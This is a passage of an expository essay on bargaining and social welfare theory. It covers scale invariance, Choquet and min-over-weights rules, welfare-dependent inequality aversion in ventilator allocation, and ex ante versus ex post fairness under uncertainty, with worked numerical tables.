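| 5 | (0, 6) | (8.6, 1.7) | (0, 6) | (6, 3) |

As the factor multiplying Bob's utilities rises, he at first gets nothing under the Choquet rule, then 4. His gain then falls because he needs less capital to keep up with Ann. Once the factor passes 14/3, he produces so much measured utility that he gets everything. An arbitrator who knows only that the right factor lies between 1 and 4 can conclude only that Bob should get between 2 and 4.

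The arbitrator also can't let Bob choose the factor, because he would choose 5. Scale invariance removes this incentive, but people can still gain by misreporting other things. Kıbrıs analyses the tariff negotiation as a game in which each side reports its own payoff function, and finds that under the Nash solution both sides do best by pretending not to be risk-averse.

### What scale invariance rules out

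Suppose two patients share ten doses of a painkiller. Each dose spares the first patient 10 units of pain and the second, who has a mild itch, 0.1. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give them five doses each. They have to, because under scale invariance the difference between 10 and 0.1 is only a difference in units. The Choquet rule with weights of 0.3 gives all ten doses to the first patient, and would still do so if the itch were ten times worse. (Maximin applied to gains gives 9.9 doses to the patient with the itch, so comparing people does not guarantee a sensible answer.)

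If comparisons like this make sense, scale invariance is a substantive requirement rather than a point about notation. In the paper on responsibility for skills, Nakamura assumes that they do and justifies the axiom differently. If Bob works harder and doubles what he can produce from any amount of capital, he should end up with twice as much. The axiom then holds people responsible for their productivity. This is reasonable if Ann and Bob had the same opportunities and Bob is less productive because he was lazy, but not if the cause is a disability or his parents' poverty.

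Bob's numbers can therefore double for two different reasons, which cannot be told apart from the numbers alone. If only the notation changes, moving capital from him to Ann is a mistake. If he becomes as productive as Ann, the move may be fair, because he then needs only three units of capital to do as well as she does.

### Scale invariance or full independence

Nakada and Nakamura give a short argument that scale invariance and full independence together leave almost no choice of rule. With efficiency and continuity, full independence means that the solution maximises a fixed ranking. Multiplying someone's utility by a positive number adds a constant to its logarithm, so scale invariance means that adding the same vector to two lists of logarithms doesn't change how they rank. The same condition on utilities gave weighted sums, so here the ranking must be by a weighted sum of logarithms,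 or equivalently a weighted product of utilities.

Among Choquet rules, only those that maximise a single person's utility pass both tests. A Choquet integral has straight indifference curves as long as people's order by utility stays the same, whereas a weighted product of utilities with two or more positive weights has curved ones.

Nakamura investigates what becomes possible when independence applies only between problems in which everyone has the same best possible gain. The other axioms are scale invariance, anonymity, continuity and a form of efficiency. The proof has four steps:

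- Scale invariance lets us divide each person's gain by that person's best possible gain, bi, so that everyone's best becomes 1.
- The weaker independence axiom gives one ranking of the resulting fractions. It has a score that doubles when all the fractions double.
- In logarithms, doubling becomes adding a constant. A theorem from the study of choice under uncertainty, by Chandrasekher and colleagues, says that any such score is the highest of several minimums, each taken over weighted sums with an added term.
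- Undoing the logarithms turns the weighted sums into weighted products.

The solution therefore maximises

max over c of [ min over w of c(w) × (x1/b1)^w1 × ... × (xn/bn)^wn ].

Nakamura interprets this as an optimistic planner who consults cautious experts. Each expert has a function c, which is lower for weight vectors w that the expert finds more reasonable. The expert multiplies the product by c(w) for each w and reports the lowest result, and the planner believes the most favourable report.

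At (4, 4), Ann gets 1/3 of her best gain and Bob gets 2/3 of his. If there is one expert, who accepts only equal weights, the score is √(1/3 × 2/3), or about 0.47, and the rule is the Nash solution. If the expert finds all weights equally reasonable, the minimum puts all the weight on Ann's fraction, so the score is 1/3. The rule is then the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, at least on convex problems. If the expert accepts any weights between 1/3 and 2/3, the score is 0.42. All three rules give (6, 3) a score of 0.5.

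With one expert and a set of equally acceptable weights, the solutions range from Nash to Kalai–Smorodinsky. Nakamura narrows the class to this range by adding two axioms for people who produce goods over several periods. The choice must not depend on the period in which the arbitrator evaluates the results, and switching between two chosen technologies must be at least as good as sticking to one. Without these axioms, the class extends well beyond this range and includes maximising the largest fraction, which gives somebody their best outcome however badly the others do.

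Nakamura's other theorem restores full independence and replaces scale invariance with homogeneity, which requires only that if everyone's utilities are multiplied by the same number, the choice is too. The formula is the same but uses the gains themselves instead of fractions. The resulting class of solutions contains the Nash solution, maximin (the "egalitarian" solution) and the utilitarian sum.

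It also contains every Choquet rule with a symmetric capacity, because these rules satisfy all the axioms. The integral doubles when everyone's gains double, which gives homogeneity, and a symmetric capacity gives anonymity. Full independence holds because the rule maximises a fixed score, and continuity holds because that score is continuous. The efficiency axiom has two parts. First, it must be impossible for everyone to gain relative to a chosen vector. This holds because raising everyone's utility by the same small amount raises the score by that amount. Second, there must be at least one chosen vector from which no one can gain without a loss to someone else. The chosen vector with the largest total utility has this property, since a gain without a loss would produce another vector with the highest score and a larger total.

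The products in these formulas can represent an ordinary average, so using them does not in itself favour Nash. For (6, 2), an expert who accepts only the weights 3/4 and 1/4, with c = 0.877, gets a product of 4.56 and reports 0.877 × 4.56 = 4, which is the mean. If there is one such expert for every pair of weights, each with a suitable c, the most favourable report is always the mean. The difference between the two theorems is the choice between scale invariance and full independence.

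### Common scales and bargaining power

Nakamura thinks the right choice depends on the arbitrator's purpose. Scale invariance and weak independence are compelling if the outcome should reflect bargaining power. If the goal is to maximise an outside measure of social welfare, scale invariance is the doubtful axiom instead. *Rational Bargaining* similarly recommends different utilitarian rules for different cases: the plain sum when utilities have "absolute meaning", for example as willingness to pay, and otherwise a sum in which each person's gain is first divided by their best possible gain.

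A health service sharing out painkillers is a clear case for comparing people's utilities, because it has a rough common scale and a patient should not get more doses for being a tougher negotiator. Two firms dividing a profit also have a common scale, money, but they may want the agreement to reflect their bargaining power. Kıbrıs describes the weighted Nash solution as a way to do this. In the Ann and Bob problem, a weight of 2/3 on Ann gives (8, 2) instead of (6, 3). Someone still has to justify the 2/3, which is no easier than justifying a capacity.

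The case for scale invariance is strongest when the aim is to predict an agreement. Kıbrıs reports a result by Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky about two people who take turns proposing a division until one accepts. As both become more patient, the outcome approaches the Nash solution. The players respond only to their own preferences, so an observer's choice of utility units can't affect what they do.

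An arbitrator's hard cases are disputes in which power should not count but nobody has a convincing scale for comparing utilities, such as when siblings divide their parents' belongings. Arrow suggested that an observer could ask whether it would be better to be oneself in one situation or another person in a different one. Harsanyi went further and thought that people would share a single underlying preference once we set aside their personal characteristics. D'Aspremont and Gevers leave open whether this would prevent serious disagreement between observers. Such comparisons are credible when one person is in agony and another has an itch, but much less so when a factor of 2 matters, as it does between Ann and Bob. The arbitrator might do better to divide the belongings equally than to rely on any of these rules.

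### Dividing by each person's best outcome

The normalised Choquet rule is a compromise. It expresses each person's gain as a fraction of their best possible gain, then scores these fractions together. With a symmetric capacity, the rule satisfies all the axioms of Nakamura's first theorem, including scale invariance. For two people, adding one more axiom singles out these rules. This axiom requires that if both people have the same best outcome and their utilities rise by the same amount, the choice rises by that amount too. The score of the fractions is then consistent with common changes of unit and zero point, which with two people makes it a Choquet integral.

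The rule gives up full independence, so it can reverse its ranking of two agreements, as the earlier cap on person 1's gain showed. D'Aspremont and Gevers report a related objection by Arrow to summing utilities after rescaling each person's worst and best outcomes to 0 and 1. Under that method, adding an option that everyone considers the worst can change which option comes first. In bargaining, the disagreement point fixes the bottom of the scale, but a new best outcome for one person can still change the top choice.

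The normalised rule also loses comonotonic additivity for the gains themselves. Suppose the only agreements are (10, 2) and (4, 3). With weights of 0.3, both the plain and the normalised Choquet rule pick (10, 2). A subsidy then adds 20 to person 1's gain from either agreement. Person 1 was already ahead in both, so the plain rule still picks the first agreement, now (30, 2). The normalised rule switches to (24, 3), because the 6 units that person 1 would lose are now a fifth of their best outcome instead of three fifths. The loss might matter less to person 1 after the subsidy, but that justification depends on absolute gains, which the normalised rule ignores.

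The normalised rule also compares people, because it treats everyone's best outcome as equally valuable. It therefore still gives five doses to the patient with the itch. This may be the least arbitrary assumption available to an arbitrator who knows nothing about the stakes, but the rule makes no use of anything the arbitrator does know about them.

Nakamura's paper on skills suggests normalizing the gains only partly, by dividing each gain by the person's best gain raised to a power between 0 and 1. With weights of 0.3, a power of 0 gives Ann and Bob (4, 4), a power of 1 gives (6, 3), and a power of 1/2 gives about (5, 3.5). This suits an arbitrator who can compare Ann with Bob and thinks Bob is partly responsible for being less productive. It does not help an arbitrator who lacks a common scale, because at any power below 1 the choice still depends on Bob's units.

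## Sets of weights in place of one capacity

An arbitrator who cannot say exactly how much weight each person deserves may still be able to give a range. Suppose one partner in a firm invested at least as much as the other, but at most twice as much, and the arbitrator thinks that weights should be proportional to investments. The first partner's weight is then between 1/2 and 2/3, so the agreement (6, 3) has a weighted sum between 4.5 and 5, and (3, 6) has one between 4 and 4.5. A cautious arbitrator can score each agreement by its lowest sum, 4.5 for the first and 4 for the second.

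This is a min-over-weights rule. It starts from a set W of personal weight vectors, each of which sums to 1, and gives x the score

M(x) = the lowest value of w1x1 + ... + wnxn over all w in W.

Mongin and Pivato's continuum between Harsanyi and Rawls consists of such rules. Hinojosa and Mármol (2009), in *Soluciones utilitarias de compromiso en problemas multi-objetivo con información parcial*, apply the same score to decisions with several goals, where the decision maker knows that one goal matters at least as much as another but not by how much. They prove that only the corners of W matter, so the arbitrator above needs to compute just two sums, for weights of 1/2 and 2/3. If linear inequalities describe the feasible vectors, a linear programme can find the best one by maximising a number t, with every corner's weighted sum required to be at least t. A planner for ten people can therefore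 state a few inequalities between weights instead of 1,022 capacity values.

Hinojosa and Mármol also consider a symmetric W, in which reordering any weight vector gives another vector in W. If W has more than one element and the feasible set is convex and symmetric, every chosen vector gives everyone the same utility. This is because the average of all reorderings of an unequal feasible vector is also feasible, and its score is the unequal vector's mean utility. The unequal vector scores less than this mean, because some weights in W put more on the people who have less. A cautious planner who doesn't know whom to favour therefore chooses equality, even without disliking inequality itself.

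### Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which a journal published in 1989, characterise this rule for a gambler who considers several probability distributions possible. If we replace states with people and take the utility numbers as given, their axioms are these:

- The ranking is complete and transitive, and it does not treat all vectors as equally good.
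- If x is better than y and y is better than z, some average of x and z is better than y and another is worse than y (continuity).
- If nobody has less in x than in y, then x is at least as good as y (monotonicity).
- Averaging x and y with the same equal vector, in the same proportions, never changes which of them is better (certainty-independence).
- If x and y are equally good, any average of them is at least as good as either (uncertainty aversion, which here becomes a dislike of inequality).

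A ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if it comes from a min-over-weights rule, and the closed convex set W is unique for each such ranking.

Certainty-independence replaces comonotonic independence, and therefore comonotonic additivity. Gilboa and Schmeidler find it more appealing because a decision maker can picture a mixture with a constant vector more easily than one with an arbitrary vector. It is also weaker than comonotonic independence, which implies it because a constant vector is comonotonic with every vector.

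Certainty-independence implies that doubling all utilities doubles the score, and that M(x + y) = M(x) + M(y) whenever one of the two vectors gives everyone the same amount. In all other cases, the last axiom requires only that M(x + y) ≥ M(x) + M(y). If x and y have the same score, their average has at least that score, and doubling the average gives the result. If x scores more than y, we add the difference in scores to everyone's utility in y, apply the same argument, and subtract the difference at the end.

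The vectors that score more than x form a convex region with x on its edge, so some plane through x has the whole region on one side. The slopes of this plane give a weight vector, and monotonicity ensures that no weight is negative. W is the set of these weight vectors for all x.

### Comonotonic vectors that still offset each other

Timonin notes that for two people, the min-over-weights rules are exactly the Choquet rules with convex capacities. Suppose person 1's weight can lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8. The lowest weighted sum uses 0.3 when person 1 has the higher utility and 0.8 when person 1 has the lower utility, so it is the Choquet integral with v(1) = 0.3 and v(2) = 0.2.

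With three or more people, every convex capacity still gives a min-over-weights rule, with its core as the set of weights W, but many other sets of weights do not correspond to any capacity. One example is the line segment with endpoints (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2).

| Vector | Sum with (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | Sum with (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
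| (4, 2, 0) | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The vectors (3, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) are comonotonic and their scores add up to 1.8, but their sum scores 2.0. The vector (3, 1, 0) looks worst if person 2 has a high weight, and (1, 1, 0) looks worst if person 3 does. Both weights cannot be high at once, so adding the vectors reduces the planner's exposure to a mistake about the weights, even though both vectors rank the people in the same order.

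A planner who asks only about vectors of ones and zeros would not notice this. Under this W, their scores are v(1) = 0.2, v(2) = 0.1, v(3) = 0.2, v(12) = 0.6, v(13) = 0.4 and v(23) = 0.5. These scores form a convex capacity, but its Choquet integral gives (4, 2, 0) a score of 1.6 instead of the 2.0 it gets under W. The two differ because W can be smaller than the core, as Gilboa and Schmeidler point out. Here the core also contains (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which is not in W.

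Conversely, a Choquet rule with a non-convex capacity, such as the carers' capacity, is not a min-over-weights rule. It ranks some averages of equally good vectors below the vectors themselves, which the last axiom forbids.

The case for the wider family holds even without doubt about particular people. Subtracting half the standard deviation from the mean is an anonymous rule that fails comonotonic additivity, as (0, 0, 3) and (0, 3, 3) showed. For three people, it is a min-over-weights rule whose W contains every weight vector within a distance of about 0.29 from equal weights. The weights in W that give (0, 0, 3) its lowest value put 0.45 on each of persons 1 and 2. For (0, 3, 3), they put 0.57 on person 1 and about 0.22 on person 2. Anyone who considers the standard deviation a reasonable measure of inequality has to reject comonotonic additivity but can keep all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's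 axioms.

### What the weaker axiom costs

Changing a bystander's utility can change the decision under a min-over-weights rule even if the bystander stays last, whereas under a Choquet rule it can do so only if the bystander's rank changes. In the next table, which uses the same W as before, persons 1 and 2 can have utilities (10, 5) or (8, 6), and person 3 is the bystander, with the same utility either way.

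| Situation | Score with (10, 5) | Score with (8, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Person 3 has 0 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Person 3 has 4 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Person 3 has 4, and persons 1 and 2 each get 5 more | 9.8 | 9.2 |

The three people are in the same order in all six vectors, so any Choquet rule would rank the two options the same way in every row. This rule reverses the ranking twice. A planner who uses it cannot compare two wage reforms without knowing people's pensions, even if the pensions leave everyone in the same order.

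It is also unclear what the worst case means for weights on people, which are moral judgements. A gambler who relies on the wrong probabilities may lose money, but no later event will show which weights were right. A planner who assigned probabilities to the weight vectors and took the expected score would get a weighted sum again, with the average weights. Chambers (2017), in *Multi-Utilitarianism in Two-Agent Quasilinear Social Choice*, uses probabilities differently, to average over weighted utilitarian rules instead of taking the worst case.

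Hinojosa and Mármol's other interpretation of W, in which each member of a group may supply different weights, avoids this difficulty. A vector then scores at least t exactly when every member gives it at least t. A committee can reasonably want an option that all its members can accept, whether or not there is a fact about whose weights are right. But this rule gives the most pessimistic member a lot of influence, and members who know the rule have a reason to exaggerate.

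### Multi-utilitarian bargaining

Hinojosa and colleagues applied this idea to bargaining in their inequality-averse multi-utilitarian solutions, the larger family they obtained by weakening linear and restricted invariance.

The last two rows of the table show why restricted invariance is too strong for such a class. If the only agreements are (10, 5, 4) and (8, 6, 4), the rule picks the second. A subsidy of (5, 5, 0) ranks people in the same order as both agreements, so restricted invariance would require the choice to move from (8, 6, 4) to (13, 11, 4), but the rule switches to (15, 10, 4). Because the subsidy leaves out person 3, the weight vector with a high weight on person 3 now gives the lowest weighted sum, and that vector also gives person 1 more weight than person 2.

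An equal subsidy raises every score by the same amount, whatever the set of weights, so everyone gets the subsidy and the rest of the agreement stays the same. Negotiators may find it reasonable to require this for equal subsidies, but see no reason to require it for unequal subsidies that preserve the order of the parties' utilities. If so, they have a reason to prefer multi-utilitarian solutions to Choquet rules.

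These solutions still depend on how people's utilities compare. Nakamura's scale-invariant rule with one expert and a set of equally acceptable weights does not depend on the units used to measure each person's utility. When utilities are written as logarithms, the rule takes a minimum over the set of weights, and Nakamura presents it as a link between bargaining theory and Gilboa and Schmeidler's work.

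### Weights that depend on the level of welfare

Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, propose rules that are closer to utilitarian when society is badly off and closer to Rawlsian when it is well off. Similarly, hospitals normally treat the sickest patients first, but in an emergency many switch to those most likely to survive. The paper cites New York State's 2015 pandemic ventilator guidelines, whose main goal was to save the most lives, and a New Orleans hospital where, after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, staff first evacuated patients who could walk and left the critically ill until last.

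Switching criteria at a threshold does not work, because each criterion can lead to a welfare level at which the planner should have used the other. Suppose the planner maximises the mean in a crisis, when social welfare is below 0.4, and the minimum otherwise. Two patients have survival chances of 0.1 and 0.5, and the only ventilator would double the chance of whoever gets it. Maximising the mean gives the ventilator to the stronger patient and produces a welfare level of 0.55, which is not a crisis, so the planner should have maximised the minimum. Maximising the minimum gives it to the weaker patient and produces a level of 0.2, which is a crisis, so the planner should have maximised the mean.

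Echenique and colleagues let the set of weights depend on the welfare level v and require the two to agree. The score of x is the number v for which

v = the lowest weighted sum of x over W(v).

If W(v) expands continuously as v rises, the left-hand side rises and the right-hand side falls or stays the same, so they are equal at exactly one value of v.

The theorem for this case uses monotonicity, continuity and three further axioms, in which c stands for the vector that gives everyone c:

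- If x and y are both better than c, so is any average of them.
- If x is as good as c, so is any average of x and c (mixing invariance).
- If x is better than c, it remains better when we multiply all utilities in both vectors by the same number between 0 and 1 (increasing inequality aversion).

A ranking satisfies the axioms if and only if it comes from sets W(v) that change continuously and never shrink as v rises. Mixing invariance is certainty-independence applied only to the equal vector that is as good as x.

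The proof defines W(c) as the set of weight vectors for which every utility vector ranked above everyone getting c has a weighted sum of at least c. These sets expand as c rises. Let w be in W(c) and let d be greater than c. If x is ranked above everyone getting d, the third axiom implies that (c/d)x is ranked above everyone getting c. The weighted sum of (c/d)x under w is then at least c, so the weighted sum of x is at least d, and w is also in W(d).

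A simple special case uses the blend of the mean and the minimum, for utilities between 0 and 1, and sets the weight r on the minimum equal to v. Solving v = (1 − v) × mean + v × minimum gives

v = mean / (1 + mean − minimum).

| All utilities multiplied by | Equal vector | Score | Unequal vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.500 | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.462 |
| 2/3 | (0.33, 0.33) | 0.333 | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.333 |
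| 0.2 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.100 | (0.18, 0.06) | 0.113 |

No Choquet integral can produce this reversal, because multiplying all utilities by 0.2 multiplies every Choquet score by 0.2 and leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking also stays the same under a min-over-weights rule with a fixed set of weights, the product of utilities, or the sum of their square roots.

With the fixed point, the score rises from 0.33 to 0.4 when (1, 0.5, 0) becomes (1, 1, 0), a gain for one person with no loss to anyone. If r were simply set to the mean, the score would fall from 0.25 to 0.22, so the same gain would make the outcome rank lower. *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* (2021) identifies a related danger in tax policy. Economists have proposed welfare weights that go beyond a standard social welfare function, and the paper proves that such weights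 do not correspond to any consistent ranking unless they are "structurally utilitarian". The fixed point avoids such inconsistency because it gives every utility vector a single number.

### The ventilator model

In the main application, some patients are weak and survive with probability 0.1 without a ventilator, while the rest are strong and survive with probability 0.5. A ventilator doubles either probability. Echenique and colleagues prove that the best policy is always either to treat as many strong patients as possible first, which maximises expected survivors, or to treat as many weak patients as possible first.

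Under the score above, if there are ventilators for half the patients, the weak come first as long as they make up less than 18.75% of all patients. If there are ventilators for only 30% of patients, this limit falls to 16.25%. The planner therefore moves towards saving the most lives when ventilators are scarcer, as in the guidelines.

But a Choquet rule with fixed weights behaves in much the same way. If there are too few ventilators for all the weak patients, the lowest survival chance is 0.1 under either policy, so the ranking depends on the mean. If there are enough for almost everyone, the means are nearly equal, so the ranking depends on the minimum. This holds for the blend with any fixed r strictly between 0 and 1. With r = 3/7, for example, the limit is 18.75% whether ventilators cover 50% or 30% of patients. The welfare-dependent weights add only the fall to 16.25% here.

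The change in hospital practice is weak evidence that planners' values should change in a crisis. A planner with constant values would also change policy, because a crisis changes which outcomes are feasible. Both versions of the model also have the same defect as the blend did with two trapped people. Under either version, a hospital that could treat all but one of the weak patients would have no reason to give them priority.

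### Should proportional changes matter?

A ranking is homogeneous if multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number never changes it. The argument for homogeneity is strongest when the unit is arbitrary. Two firms dividing a profit should reach the same split whether they count in euros or in thousands of euros. With a rule whose weights depend on welfare levels, they will do so only if they also convert the levels at which the weights change. Such a rule therefore needs an absolute scale, on which a particular number marks a crisis, as survival probabilities provide. Gains from bargaining usually have no such scale.

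Critics of homogeneity disagree about which way inequality aversion should change. Echenique and colleagues quote Serge-Christophe Kolm on the agreements that ended the French strikes of 1968, which raised all pay by 13%. Labourers on 80 pounds a month got 10 pounds more and executives on 800 got 100 more, and radicals thought this greatly increased inequality. Their complaint fits increasing inequality aversion, because the relative gap seemed worse to them after the rise even though it hadn't changed.

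In other cases, aversion to inequality may instead be stronger when people have less. Echenique and colleagues suggest that $50,000 for each of two people may be better than $95,000 and $25,000, but that $190,000 and $50,000 may be better than $100,000 each. They cite a 2025 study by Costa-Font and Cowell in which people's aversion to inequality fell as their income rose. They also note that Indonesia directed scholarships to its poorest students during the 1997 financial crisis, the reverse of what hospitals do in a crisis.

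A second theorem covers these cases with sets W(v) that shrink as v rises. It requires that a vector in which anyone has zero be as bad as one in which everyone has zero. More than one welfare level may now be consistent. Suppose the planner uses the minimum up to a level of 4 and the mean above it. Then 3 and 6 are both consistent for (3, 9), and the score is defined as the lower one. The score can also jump, from 4 for (4, 9) to about 6.5 as soon as the first person has slightly more than 4.

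A defender of homogeneity can answer the income examples without changing the rule, because income is not utility. If each person's utility is the square root of their income above $20,000, the plain sum of utilities favours equality in the first pair and inequality in the second. The sum is homogeneous in utilities, and the reversal comes entirely from how income affects utility.

Survival chances are harder to explain away this way, because they are already close to what the planner cares about. Choosing the unequal vector lowers the worse-off person's survival chance by 0.2 in the first row of the table and by 0.04 in the last row. If absolute losses matter most, accepting the second loss but not the first is reasonable. If proportions matter most, the two cases should have the same answer, because the worse-off person loses 40% of their chance in both.

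Someone persuaded by the argument from absolute losses may not need welfare-dependent weights, because the Kolm–Pollak rule also becomes more tolerant of inequality as all utilities shrink proportionally, and it gives bystanders no influence. The two approaches differ when everyone loses the same amount. If we subtract 0.25 from each utility in the first row, the vectors become (0.25, 0.25) and (0.65, 0.05). The Kolm–Pollak ranking stays the same because the absolute gaps have not changed, but under the special case above the unequal vector moves ahead, by about 0.27 to 0.25. A planner therefore needs welfare-dependent weights only if a low level of welfare in society is itself a reason to tolerate inequality. The worse-off person, whose chance of survival is 0.05 under the unequal vector and 0.25 under the equal one, could reasonably see low welfare as a reason to tolerate less inequality.

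## Uncertain outcomes: fairness before or after chance

The survival chances in the ventilator model describe patients before anyone knows who will live. Two patients who each have a 0.5 chance of survival are equal at that point, but very unequal afterwards if only one survives. A planner who cares about equality has to decide whether to assess it before or after the outcomes are known.

When a policy's results are uncertain, its utilities form a table with one row for each state of the world and one column for each person. The ex ante method averages each column to get each person's expected utility, then applies a fairness rule to those averages. The ex post method applies the fairness rule to each row, then averages the scores.

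In an example from *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities* (Gajdos and Maurin, 2004), workers in two equally large sectors all earn $1,000 a month without international trade. With trade, wages stay at $1,000 in one sector, while in the other they rise to $1,500 if foreign demand is strong and fall to $600 if it is weak. Suppose strong and weak demand are equally likely and the planner applies the two-person Gini weights to wages, 3/4 on the lower and 1/4 on the higher. Expected wages with trade are $1,000 and $1,050, which score $1,012.50, so the ex ante method ranks trade above no trade, which scores $1,000. The ex post method ranks trade below no trade, because the wages score $1,125 if demand is strong and $700 if it is weak, an average of $912.50.

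### Three policies

*On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* (Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1997) compares three policies for two people and two equally likely states. Here the people are Ann and Bob, the states are the results of a coin toss, and each pair of utilities lists Ann's first.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Ex post score | Ex ante score | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
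| Shared fate | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin decides the winner | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Ann always wins | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second policy seems fairer than the third because Bob has a chance, but the ex post method ranks them equally, since one person has 1 and the other has 0 in every case. The first policy seems fairer than the second because nobody ends up behind. The ex ante method ranks those two equally, since both people expect 0.5 under either policy, and only the average of the two methods distinguishes all three policies.

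An equal-weight sum gives the same result whether we average over states first or add up people first, so we don't have to choose between the two methods. But it gives all three policies the same score.

### Treating the table as one long vector

We can treat the four entries of such a table as if they belonged to four people: Ann after heads, Bob after heads, Ann after tails and Bob after tails. The ex post score is then a Choquet integral. If the four entries have the same order in two tables, Ann and Bob also have the same order within each state. Adding the two tables therefore adds their scores in each state, and so adds their average scores across states.

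The ex ante score lacks this property, because two tables can have their four entries in the same order but Ann's and Bob's expected utilities in different orders.

| Table | Ann, heads | Bob, heads | Bob, tails | Ann, tails | Ex post | Ex ante | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 |

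The entries never rise from left to right, so the first two tables are comonotonic. But Ann has the higher expected utility in the first, and Bob does in the second. These gaps cancel in the sum of the tables, where both have expected utility 1. The average of the two methods therefore assigns the sum a value of 0.875 instead of the 0.75 that comonotonic additivity requires. This is why Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler place the average outside the family of "comonotonically linear" measures.

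The average of the ex ante and ex post scores is still a min-over-weights rule. In a single state, the Gini score is the lowest weighted sum when Ann's weight can be anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4. Her weights after heads and after tails can differ by up to 1/2 under the ex post method, must be equal under the ex ante method, and can differ by up to 1/4 under the average. If the coin decides the winner, the sum is lowest when Ann's weight is 1/4 smaller after heads, when she wins, than after tails, when she loses. The score is then (1 − 1/4)/2 = 0.375, as in the table of policies.

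Mongin and Pivato prove more generally that the set of weights for any such mixture contains the ex ante set and lies inside the ex post set.

The three policies alone do not rule out a Choquet rule on the four entries, because a capacity can score each table of ones and zeros separately. Suppose a planner uses the Choquet rule that agrees with the average on all such tables. This rule gives the sum above a score of 0.75, the same as a table in which both people have 1.25 after heads and 0.25 after tails. Both tables have Gini scores of 1.25 after heads and 0.25 after tails, but each person expects 1 in the first table and only 0.75 in the second. The planner therefore gives the first table no credit for offering both people better prospects, even though the two tables' distributions are equally good in each state.

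### Why welfare should lie between the two scores

Gajdos and Maurin propose axioms that exclude this rule. They interpret the entries as incomes and make no assumptions about people's own preferences. Their five axioms are these:

- The ranking of tables is complete, transitive and continuous.
- More income for everyone in every state is better.
- Suppose that, in every state, one policy's distribution is at least as good as the other's, and that every person's prospects are at least as good too. Then the policy is at least as good, and it is better if any of these comparisons is strict (dominance).
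- Suppose each income is a personal factor multiplied by a factor for the state, and two policies have the same personal factors. Then the policy whose state factors form the better gamble is better (conditional dominance).
- Multiplying all incomes by the same positive number does not change the ranking.

To apply dominance, one evaluates a distribution as if it were certain, and a person's prospects as if everyone shared them. Gajdos and Maurin acknowledge that the last axiom is debatable when people need a minimum income to survive. They get a similar result by instead requiring that adding the same amount to every entry leave the ranking unchanged.

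By the theorem, the value of a policy must lie strictly between its ex ante and ex post evaluations if they differ. The policy in which the coin decides the winner shows why. By dominance, it is better than giving both people 0.25 for certain, because the Gini score is 0.25 in every state under both policies but each person's expected income is 0.5 with the coin. It is worse than giving both people 0.5 for certain, because each person's expected income is the same but the distribution in each state is better without the coin. Its value is therefore between 0.25 and 0.5.

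For other policies, the proof builds two comparison tables. Each entry is a person's ex ante value times a state's ex post value, divided by one of the two overall evaluations. Conditional dominance and the last axiom fix the values of these tables, one at each end of the range.

The word "strictly" depends on the second half of the dominance axiom. A planner who uses only the ex post method accepts that a policy is at least as good when it is at least as good in every state and for every person, but considers the coin exactly as good as 0.25 for both people, since the scores in each state are equal. A planner who uses only the ex ante method considers the coin exactly as good as 0.5 for both. Defenders of either method must therefore deny that an improvement in one respect, with no loss in the other, always makes a policy better.

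The axioms do not imply that shared fate is best. A planner who treats people alike and states alike must rank the three policies in the table's order, in the reverse order, or as equally good. The reverse order results if the planner dislikes uncertainty more than inequality. Hayashi and Lombardi (2016), in *Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs*, give a reason for the reverse order. If 1 means surviving a disaster and 0 means dying, shared fate has an even chance of wiping out the whole society, while the other policies guarantee one survivor. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, suspects that such intuitions come from concern for later generations. If so, the table should include those generations as additional people.

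Gajdos and Maurin also criticise the assumption, built into every min-over-weights rule, that an average of two equally good tables is at least as good as either. They see no reason why preferences over uncertain outcomes must satisfy it, and their five axioms do not require it. For example, a planner could score a gamble by putting a weight of 0.6 on the better state and 0.4 on the worse. Shared fate and its mirror image, in which both people win after heads, then score 0.6 each, but the average of the two tables gives everyone 0.5 for certain and scores 0.5. This planner likes risk, which may be unwise in public policy, but can still satisfy all five axioms by averaging the ex ante and ex post scores.

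The five axioms also let the weights on the two evaluations vary from policy to policy. Two more axioms make the weights depend only on which evaluation is higher. One requires a policy to be at least as good as another if both of its overall evaluations are at least as high. The other requires the ranking to stay the same when the same amount is added to every entry. If the planner uses expected values and the Gini rule, the ex ante score is never below the ex post score, because averaging can only offset inequalities. The weight is therefore fixed, as in Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler's proposal. The planner still has to choose it, and in the trade example, trade is ranked higher only if the weight on the ex ante score exceeds 0.875.

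### The case for using only one method

According to Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2014), anyone more egalitarian than Harsanyi's theorem allows must choose between irrationality and paternalism. The ex ante method can be criticized as irrational and the ex post method as paternalistic.

Adler and Sanchirico's *Inequality and Uncertainty* (2006) compares two policies for two equally well-off people. The first raises one person's well-being by 900, and each person is equally likely to be the one who gains. The second raises both people's well-being by 400. With Gini weights, the first policy scores 450 ex ante but 225 ex post, so the ex post method picks the second policy even though the first gives each person higher expected well-being. Adler and Sanchirico still defend the ex post method. They show that any social welfare function that favours equality, when applied ex post, will sometimes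 pick a policy that gives everyone lower expected well-being.

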